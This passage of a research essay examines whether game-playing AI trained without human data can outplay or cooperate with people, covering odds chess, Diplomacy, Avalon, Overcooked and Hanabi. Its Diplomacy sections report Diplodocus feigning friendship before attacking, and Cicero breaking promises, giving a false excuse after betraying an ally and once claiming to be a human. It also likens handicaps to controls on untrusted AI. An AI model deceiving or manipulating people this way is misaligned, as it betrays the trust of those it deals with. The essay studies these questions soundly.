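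These were still good results. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports, citing the Korean press, that KataGo had dominated professionals in earlier two-stone games and that few people expected Shin to win more than once. Three games are too few to show who would win a longer match on the same terms. Pim Niemeijer also had time to study his opponent, but he lost heavily to Ataraxos at Stratego, where he played without a handicap.

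According to the Chinese report, human opponents also tend to become more cautious when KataGo starts a fight or leaves one of its weak groups undefended, because they assume it has already worked out the answer. KataGo gets this benefit from its reputation, without any model of people, though in a handicap game caution may suit the player who is ahead.

### Why knowing people matters more from behind

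The handicap changes what a program needs to know. From an even position, a program can aim for moves that are good against everybody. From a lost position there are no such moves, because a perfect opponent wins whatever the program does. All its moves are equally good by the standard of equilibrium play, and the program can only win if the opponent makes a mistake. What it needs to compare is

chance of escape after move a = Σ p(m | a),

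where the sum covers every reply m that throws away the win, and p(m | a) is the probability that this opponent plays it.

Suppose that a losing chess program has two moves to choose from, and the opponent has 30 legal replies to each. After move A, only one reply keeps the win, but it is the obvious recapture of a piece, and people play it 99% of the time. After move B, five replies keep the win, but all are quiet moves that people find only 60% of the time. A program that expects random replies will choose A, with an apparent chance of escape of 29/30, or 97%, against 83% for B. Against a person, A works 1% of the time and B 40%. (The numbers are invented.)

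A generic opponent model could provide much of this. A weakened copy of the program would also find the recapture and might also miss the quiet moves. A model of human play helps only where people make mistakes in different positions from weak programs.

KataGo's playout doubling advantage setting uses a generic opponent model. In some self-play games, one copy searches more than the other, and the network's input includes which side it is playing. The network learns to play against a weaker opponent without any human games, and KataGo can use this in handicap games.

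KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also offers a human model from July 2024, which learned to predict the moves of human players of all ranks and from different periods. It runs beside the normal network, and KataGo's release notes explain how to use it to imitate a mid-level amateur. A later version of KataGo includes a setting that gives very strong play a partly human style. The human model could also predict which mistakes a person will make in a handicap game, but there seems to be no published test of whether this helps KataGo win more games.

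### Odds chess

Chess programs provide better evidence. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned by self-play. It is modelled on AlphaZero, which applied the methods of AlphaGo Zero to chess. Volunteers have adapted it to play "at odds", starting without a knight, a rook or even its queen.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how often Leela, using ordinary search, won without its queen against one fixed opponent. Its results improved as it searched more, up to 800 positions a move, and then got worse. With enough search, Leela finds the correct reply to each of its own traps and chooses its moves as if the opponent will play that reply, so it stops setting traps.

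Joshi's remedy is to weaken the opponent that the search simulates. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops updating how often the opponent chooses each reply. If the limit is ten visits, and eight went to a tempting capture that falls into a trap and two to the reply that refutes the trap, the simulated opponent falls for the trap 80% of the time from then on. Leela's own moves still benefit from further search.

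| Positions examined per move | Leela's wins, ordinary search | Leela's wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points against people online, which would turn an even match into one where Leela scores about 70%. The rule itself contains no information about people, but it uses Leela's network to estimate the opponent's likely replies, and by then the networks in use had learned from opponents that imitate people.

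That training began in 2024. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, describes it in a forum post, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. For the first year, Leela used only a setting called contempt, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and Kaufman calls these "much stronger". In the training games, a Leela network started without some of its pieces and always faced a human-like opponent. Early opponents included Maia, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes as a network with Leela's design, trained on real games from the website Lichess. Because the two sides never swapped roles, the network learned to play the handicapped side well and to expect human moves from the other, so its search could look for replies that people tend to miss.

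Leela's odds networks did not need to train directly on human games, because they trained against programs that had. Under the definitions used here, this counts as human data.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial online match at knight odds between Leela and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its three matches against grandmasters at this handicap. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) records that in faster games against Leela, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, won 1, drew 2 and lost 13.

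Human data cannot explain all of the difference in results. Komodo is a different program and faced different grandmasters. The new networks also had far more practice at playing a piece down, particularly in the opening, which would have helped somewhat against any opponent. A better test would be to train one network against human-like opponents and another against weakened self-taught ones of the same strength, then compare their results against people. The volunteers do not appear to have tried this.

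Kaufman's comments in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) hint that the networks learned something about people in particular. He says that the odds programs do far better than normal programs when both give odds to bots trained on human games. When the opponents are traditional chess programs, he expects the advantage to be smaller but still clear. He also finds little difference between giving odds to a person and to a bot of the same strength that imitates people, which suggests that such bots are good stand-ins for people.

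People make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela gave rook odds and played at blitz speed, while its human opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, performing like a player rated 2321 on the international scale, about the level of a strong club master. It had performed at 2909 in rook-odds blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players. According to the report, everyone who beat Leela in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90–92%.

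In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more blitz games than they lost against Leela, with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20 points to 14. Like Pelrine, Xiong had learned his opponent's habits, and he said that many earlier games against the queen-odds program had helped him.

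Leela still has only a model of people in general. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its online games, suggests that Leela could improve by studying a particular opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes. The same post compares Leela's missing pieces to the restrictions developers might place on an AI they do not trust. If the comparison holds, leaving out human data would be a greater disadvantage to an AI in a contest that began with people firmly in control than it was to AlphaGo Zero in even games.

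## Diplomacy: several players, alliances and language

Libratus, Ataraxos, AlphaStar and KataGo each faced a single opposing side, which could help them only by making mistakes. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, and hardly anyone wins without help from some of the others. Researchers at Meta trained similar programs with and without human games and entered them in a tournament with people. The program trained without human games finished in the lower half, while the programs that stayed close to human play finished at or near the top.

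### The game with and without messages

The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by holding 18 centres. Every turn, players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support to succeed. Players can support each other's units, and most alliances consist of promises to do so.

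In the full game, players hold private conversations before each turn, and nothing they promise is binding. The no-press version, or gunboat, allows no messages, but players can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that is in no danger.

Many games end in a draw, and the players then share the points. Under a common scoring system, player i receives

Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²,

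where Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i holds and the sum covers all players. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they score 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

### Why the two-player guarantee fails

The seven players' shares always add up to one, so one player's gain is the other six's combined loss, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. An equilibrium strategy protected Libratus because an opponent could reduce Libratus's winnings only by increasing their own. It doesn't give the same protection in Diplomacy, where a player can make a choice that hurts both themselves and another player.

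Suppose that Austria and Italy each have a unit next to a province that Turkey defends with one unit. If one attacks and the other supports the attack, the province falls and, say, both gain a point. If both attack or both offer support, nothing happens. "Austria attacks and Italy supports" is an equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing alone, and so is "Italy attacks and Austria supports". Copies of a program that has settled on the first equilibrium will take the province every time they play together. But if one copy plays Austria with an Italian player who is used to the second, both will attack and gain nothing, even though neither has played badly by the standards it learned.

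A real game contains many such choices, including which province to attack and whom to ally with. Ten independent choices between two options would allow 1,024 sets of habits, and a program that picked one at random would agree with its partner on only five of the ten choices on average. Nothing in the rules favours the set that people happen to use, so a program has to learn it from people and can't find it through more computation.

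### DORA: superhuman with two players, average with seven

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes DipNet, the first strong neural-network program for no-press Diplomacy, which learned from more than 150,000 human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) then trained a program called DORA without human games, rewarding it only for the result.

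A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn. One of DORA's networks proposes 50 plausible sets for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA then approximates an equilibrium for that single turn, using running totals of regret much as Libratus did, and trains both networks towards the result.

This works only if the proposals include the good orders. In one game against a person, an early version of the program rated its army in Tyrolia as safe. Only two of the opponent's roughly four million possible sets of orders would dislodge the army and cut off its retreat, and human players spotted them quickly. Bakhtin and colleagues had the program take orders it already rated highly, randomly change those of a few neighbouring units, and keep any change that did better. The final version found the move that the early one had missed.

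Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the same map and rules. Five leading players took part, including the top-ranked one, and could practise against the program as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73% of 13 as France, which is the harder side. Correcting for luck reduces its overall score from 87% to 78%. Like KataGo, however, DORA could be beaten by an opponent trained solely for that purpose. The one Bakhtin and colleagues trained won about 86% of games, even when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

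In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-start" program learned the same way as DORA but began with networks trained on human games. During training, it considered only orders that the human-trained network proposed.

| Lone program | Six copies of | Lone program's score |
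|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA held SearchBot to 1.1%, which a weak program could not have done, but its play suited a table of its own copies and not other tables. The last two rows show this most clearly, since the two DORAs differed only in the random numbers used in training and neither reached an equal share among copies of the other.

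More self-play also moved programs further from human play. The program that started from human data scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. In seven-player Diplomacy, the program was losing what it had gained from human games as it practiced more, whereas in Generals.io far more practice had apparently made human games unnecessary.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

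The remedy is to let a program look for better moves but charge it for straying from what people do. It begins with an imitation policy, τ, a network trained to predict human orders. Each player then maximises

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u(π) is the average score that strategy π earns against the other players' strategies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

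D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)),

with the sum taken over all possible actions a. The number λ sets the price of straying. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best choice gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people support an ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking would raise the expected score by 0.1. With λ at 1, the program attacks 11% of the time, almost as people do. With λ at 0.1 it attacks 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it almost always attacks. If people almost never give a particular order, the program is unlikely to choose it unless its advantage is enormous.

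AlphaStar had a similar penalty, but mainly to help it explore. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used theirs to predict other players as well. Their program, Diplodocus, assumes that every player is trying to win while staying fairly close to human habits. Because people vary, it draws λ, the weight of the penalty, at random from a range of values for each player. After a more conventional first turn, it chooses its own orders with a very low λ of 0.0001, so it expects human-like play from others but is nearly free to play the best reply itself.

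Diplodocus and DORA used the same network design and almost the same training procedure, which makes this a closer comparison than any made in StarCraft or Generals.io. Against a mixed pool of programs, DORA scored 13%. The two versions of Diplodocus, which human games constrained throughout training, scored 28% and 29%. A version that started from human games but then trained without that constraint scored 15%. Human games therefore helped a great deal as a constraint throughout training but only a little as a starting point.

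### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that a program was present but not which seat it had. To discourage collusion, they received an hourly wage instead of prizes. One of the programs, BRBot, was trained only to do as well as possible against the imitation policy. The ranking covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

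| Participant | Average score | Standard error | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 50 | 32 |

Diplodocus-High scored 14 points above DORA, with a standard error of about 5, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The differences among the top entries could easily be luck, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not say that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players also judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

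DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it played roughly like an ordinary player in the seven-player game against people, even though the same method had beaten the best players in the two-player variant. This supports claim A for contests that a player cannot win without other people's cooperation.

Diplodocus also earned trust without words. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Meta's Diplomacy programs, recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, normally an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units when they needed no support, which he read as an offer to work together. When he lowered his guard, it attacked at once and crippled him. As Germany, it often built a navy and left its border with France weak, and most French players held back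 because they saw a German fleet as no threat. These are one player's recollections, and the training rewarded only the score. Still, the moves succeeded because of how people interpret such moves, so they are evidence about manipulation as well as skill.

### Cicero and negotiation in English

Conventions matter most in language, because almost any sound could mean almost anything. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) cites earlier experiments in which programs trained by talking to each other completed their tasks in a language that nobody could interpret. A Diplomacy program that used such a language could not negotiate with human players.

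The Diplomacy program Cicero learned from people at every stage. Its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on text from the internet and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. Other parts of the program learned from human moves in 125,261 games, and its self-play training penalised straying from human behaviour.

Before Cicero writes a message, its planning module predicts what everyone will do from the board and the conversations so far, and picks orders for itself. It also picks orders for the message's recipient that would suit Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly accept. The language model turns this pair of plans, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, into a message. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would give away too much. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives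 a message.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league against 82 people between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, which ranked it in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The other six players in each game shared the rest, averaging 12.4%, so the equal share of 14.3% is a fairer comparison. No one showed any sign during a game of suspecting that Cicero was a machine, though one player did in a chat afterwards.

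Cicero's messages may have contributed little to its success. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three of the seven able to send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8. In another 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so equal skill would have given it about 14 wins.

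Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people to enter their planned orders before any talk began, then checking whether a suggestion changed them. People's suggestions to other people worked 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's worked 10.9% of the time. Training on millions of human messages had made Cicero fluent, but it was only about half as persuasive as the people it played. These players knew they were playing with a program and could identify it fairly reliably by the end of a game, which may have made them less willing to listen to it.

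### The dispute over deception

The developers described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023) rejects this and accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. The paper's examples include a promise that Cicero supposedly never meant to keep and a message that presented it as a human player with a girlfriend.

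Cicero's design explains some of this behaviour. It planned orders only for the current turn, and its messages matched those orders. A model that imitates people supplied the intended moves for later turns, so a promise about next year was based on what people tend to do, not on Cicero's own planning. Cicero could also drop a plan after describing it to an ally. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

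The filter against giving too much away also made Cicero go silent when it decided to attack an ally, as Zijlstra describes in Dharna and colleagues. Every honest message would have warned the victim, so the filter rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up this excuse from its training data, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked well unless Cicero used it twice on the same player.

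Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines deception by what a system causes others to believe, whatever its designers intended, and by that standard Cicero was deceptive. Cicero did better than people on a narrower measure, how often players broke commitments. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare what players said they would do with what they then did. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, and people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of each other's. They correctly spotted only five lies in 2,276 messages between people. The software was also unreliable, because only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it could not detect when a player withheld information to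 gain an advantage or gave a false excuse.

The excuse is small but direct evidence for claim B, that excluding human data limits an AI's ability to manipulate people. To use it, Cicero needed training on what people say when they have let someone down, but not a general theory of human trust. A program trained only on its own games would not have found those words.

### DeepRole: a self-taught program that did well as a teammate

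*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, an AI built for Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties, and trained without any human data. Its success suggests that cooperation does not always require such data.

Five players receive secret roles. Two are spies, who know each other, and three belong to the resistance. One resistance member, Merlin, knows everyone's role. In each round a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission and everybody votes on it. If the vote passes, the team members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds. Resistance members must choose success, but a single spy can make the mission fail. The spies win after three failed missions, and the resistance wins after three successful ones unless one of the spies, the assassin, then correctly names Merlin.

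There are 60 ways to deal out the roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each, and after every vote and mission it raises the probability of the deals that best explain what the players did, assuming that everyone plays as it would. It also rules out any deal that the facts make impossible. For example, if a two-person mission fails, at least one of the two is a spy, however the players tend to behave.

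DeepRole played on the website ProAvalon, where people knew which players were programs and could chat freely. DeepRole sent no messages and ignored those it received. Playing with four people, it won 60.0% of 80 games, while a person in its place won 48.1%. The difference is about twice its standard error, so DeepRole was probably better than the average person there, though 80 games is a small sample. When four copies of DeepRole played with a person, the person won 38.8% of games, while a fifth copy in that place won 46.9%. DORA had also done well among its own copies, but DeepRole kept its advantage when it played with people.

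One reason is that Avalon's rules fix each player's team. The two teams have opposite interests, so a resistance member who has identified another has every reason to work with them. In Diplomacy, each player chooses allies from six others, can betray any of them, and has little reason to choose one whose moves seem to make no sense.

Avalon's rules also largely determine what an action means. A player can propose a team, vote yes or no, and pass or fail a mission, and a failed mission is evidence of a spy under any convention. Diplomacy offers an enormous number of possible orders, and a supporting order is wasted unless it exactly matches the move it supports. Partners therefore need shared expectations, which the rules don't provide. Pluribus faced an easier problem than either program because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

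When they tested DeepRole, Serrino and colleagues could not measure how good the people on the site were. They also left out conversation, which is most of Avalon as people play it and the part where human conventions would matter most. The result shows that a program can cooperate with people without human data when it can infer their loyalties from their actions, but it is little evidence of whether it could persuade them.

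### Language models since 2025

Most recent programs for these games are general-purpose language models, which learned human conventions from human text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had such models play the full game, including conversation, without special training in Diplomacy. Each played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest, usually built up a large military while keeping the other players friendly. Removing Diplomacy games from a model's training would therefore not remove its ability to negotiate, since much of that ability comes from ordinary text. Because all the opponents were language models, the scores do not measure how well these models would play against people.

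Further practice improves some of these abilities more easily than others. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small models on Avalon, Werewolf and similar games against fixed language-model opponents. Rewarding only wins gave unstable results. In Werewolf, where hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out, the average reward rose to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. Rewarding a specific skill worked better. One model's accuracy at identifying each Avalon player's side rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to sway votes when rewarded directly for it, though less reliably. Human judges rated the resulting play as more strategic and persuasive.

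Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues include eight-player Werewolf in Game Arena partly because a model must deceive in one role and detect deception in the other. Researchers can measure both abilities without risk to anyone outside the game.

Language models that practise only with each other may also drift from human play, as the Diplomacy programs did. *Beyond Survival* (2025) argues that most Werewolf research relies on models playing themselves, which produces formulaic speech, and offers more than 100 hours of video of human games as a better standard. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an experiment by Huang and Xiao in which groups of language models played Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf. Groups that had inherited sixty generations of their own strategy notes did worse than groups with no notes. This could be the same drift, or the notes could have been bad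 advice. Finding out which would require games with people before and after the models had practised among themselves.

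## Overcooked, Hanabi and driving: acting alongside people

DORA's results in seven-player Diplomacy suggest that a program can lose to people because it cannot work with potential allies. Many contests outside games also require cooperation. A company needs suppliers and customers to beat a rival, and a politician needs a coalition. If leaving out human data makes a program worse at cooperating with people, it could limit the program's ability to outplay them, even if it makes no difference in one-on-one contests.

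Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry, so it is hard to tell which of the two a program is bad at. Researchers have studied cooperation more directly in the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and simulated traffic. In both games, the players share one score. Drivers have separate destinations, but nobody gains from a crash.

### Why wrong expectations cost more in cooperation

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why a program trained without human data can beat people and still be a bad partner for them. Rohin Shah later debated Garrabrant about AI without human models.

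In a two-player zero-sum game such as poker, a program can prepare for the reply that hurts it most, and a person's mistakes can then only help it. In a cooperative game, a program that expects a perfect partner chooses the action a with the highest value of

the maximum, over all replies h, of u(a, h),

where u(a, h) is the program's score when it does a and the person does h. Any other reply then gives it at most what it expected. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the program in the competitive game expects 3 points and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game it expects 8 and gets 1, the worst result possible.

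The guarantee that protected Libratus therefore has no equivalent in cooperation. A program can protect itself by relying on its partner as little as possible, but this can lose points. Suppose a joint plan earns 8 points if the partner does their part and 1 if they don't, while working alone earns 5. If p is the chance that the partner does their part, the plan earns more on average when 8p + (1 − p) > 5, or p > 4/7 (about 57%). The rules of the game don't determine p, because it depends on the partner.

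### Overcooked with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, for two players on a small grid. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both earn 20 points. The five kitchens make cooperation difficult in different ways. In Cramped Room the players get in each other's way, in Coordination Ring they have to go round a loop in the same direction, and in Forced Coordination neither can make soup alone.

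The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two halves. They trained a network on each half to imitate human players. One imitator became a training partner, and the other stood in for people during tests. The researchers then compared agents trained with copies of themselves, in a population of three, or with the first imitator.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with each other. They did far worse with the stand-in, and struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

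In a second test, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do. They had left out 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06).

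Some failures came from arbitrary habits. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with their imitator helped only because it exposed the agent to more situations, not because it imitated people. The imitator did behave more erratically than a self-play agent. But they thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population training should then have helped too, and it didn't. They allowed, though, that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

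### Overcooked without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether varied artificial partners could replace the human model. In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random numbers. They saved each agent untrained, half-trained (when it scored about half as much as the finished version) and finished. In the second stage, they froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with them.

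The separate training runs can settle on different conventions, so some partners may go round the kitchen clockwise and others anticlockwise. The early versions play like beginners. The partners don't learn any further, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods, and earned 10 cents for each dish served. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with self-play agents, population agents or agents trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it as a partner, though their preference over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

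This is the most direct test of whether variety can replace human data in cooperation, and variety worked better. However, the human model may have been weak because Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and trained the model on half of them, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues had used. More recordings might have narrowed the gap.

Strouse and colleagues also changed the pool of partners to see which kind of variety helped. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a longer game with two kinds of partner.

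| Partners used in training | With a stand-in for people | With an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three skill levels each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, finished versions only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 agents with varied network designs, finished versions only | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 32 agents with varied network designs, three skill levels each | 9.9 | 8.4 |

Training with partners of different skill levels mattered most. A pool of only four agents at three skill levels led to 8.4 deliveries with the stand-in, far more than a pool of 32 fully trained agents did. If conventions had been the main difficulty, the 32 agents should have helped more, since each had trained separately. The agents seem mainly to have needed practice with partners who are slow, make mistakes or stand still. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved, and self-play agents almost never encounter such partners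 in training.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *OvercookedV2*. Agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they have not practised the situations those partners create, so the game is a poor test of harder kinds of coordination. Their replacement game includes tasks that require partners to agree on how to signal while they play. Covering every possible situation in training was no longer enough for agents to coordinate well.

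Another way to cover more situations is to vary the kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, plates and onions at random, and keeps only arrangements in which the players can still make soup. After 3 billion training steps, which take about five hours on one graphics processor, its agents can cooperate with new partners.

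These methods have a limit that more training cannot remove. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method, like any method without human data, may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. This problem hardly arises in Overcooked, where people try to deliver as much soup as possible and agents are rewarded for doing the same.

### Private codes in Hanabi

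Conventions matter much more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives someone else a limited hint about that person's cards, discards a card or tries to play one. A perfect score is 25, and in the version that researchers use, three mistakes end the game with a score of zero.

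Because Hanabi players can give only a few hints, they gain a lot by making each one mean more than its literal content. Two copies of a program can invent a code for this in self-play. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card in the partner's hand was safe to play, a code no person would guess.

A program that relies on such a code can do very badly with a person. At the start of the game, only 1s are playable, and 15 of the 50 cards are 1s. If a person says "red" and means only that some cards are red, the newest card is playable about 30% of the time. A program that interprets the hint using its private code plays the card anyway and makes a mistake about 70% of the time. If it did this three times in a row, it would have about a one in three chance of making three mistakes and so scoring zero.

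Two methods make such codes less likely without using human data. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed the first, Other-Play, in 2020. In a simple game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay a dollar and one pays 90 cents. Self-play agents settle on one of the dollar levers by chance. Two strangers who each pick a dollar lever at random will match one time in nine and earn 11 cents on average, but they would earn 90 cents if both chose the 90-cent lever. Other-Play trains an agent with copies of itself whose labels have been shuffled, so that "lever 3" for one may be "lever 7" for the other. The agent then learns to choose the 90-cent lever. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours, so a code that gives red a special meaning stops working.

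In off-belief learning, the second method, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. From the hint "red", it then learns only which cards are red. The agent still plans its future moves on the assumption that both players will play well. Researchers can repeat the process by training a second agent that interprets past moves as if the first agent had made them. This builds more advanced signals from literal meanings instead of from conventions that happened to arise in training.

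These methods prevent a program from inventing strange conventions, but they don't teach it the ones people use. On hanab.live, a Hanabi website, players follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of signalling techniques that they learn and combine. As in Diplomacy, a program can't work out from the rules which conventions people happen to use.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a test of whether programs can play with people who use these conventions. Tests with real people are expensive and hard to repeat, so they trained stand-ins on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the site. The stand-ins first learned to imitate the players, then improved through self-play with a penalty for straying from human play, much as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. Other researchers can train a program on a public set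 of 3,079 human games and enter it in the challenge, where it plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested off-belief learning, Fictitious Co-Play, agents trained with a model that imitates people, and the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that it is very hard to produce agents that play well with people using current methods, with or without human data. Training with varied artificial partners was enough in Overcooked, but neither that nor a few thousand human games has solved Hanabi.

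Stand-ins can also differ from people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared Overcooked games played by people with games played by programs that imitate people, and found that the imitators covered only part of the range of human play. A program that does well with a stand-in may therefore have trouble with people who play in less typical ways.

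Ataraxos, the program that beat the best Stratego player, set records in Hanabi with the same general method. Sokota and colleagues had each version play 10,000 games with every player searching before each move.

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.654 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.863 | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.852 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 24.410 | 58.1% |

For comparison, the public human games average 23.37 with two players and 23.25 with three, and these averages overstate how well people play because the set contains no game that scored below 13. But every player in the Ataraxos games was a copy of the same program, so the scores don't show how well it would play with people. Ataraxos could win at Stratego even if it was wrong about how Niemeijer chose his moves, but in Hanabi, misreading a partner's hint leads directly to a mistake that hurts both players.

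### Driving without human examples

Driving has fewer conventions than Hanabi, and some of them are essential. Traffic flows equally well whether everyone drives on the left or on the right, but a newcomer has to know which side to use. Drivers also rely on shared expectations about who goes first at a junction and how much space to leave between cars.

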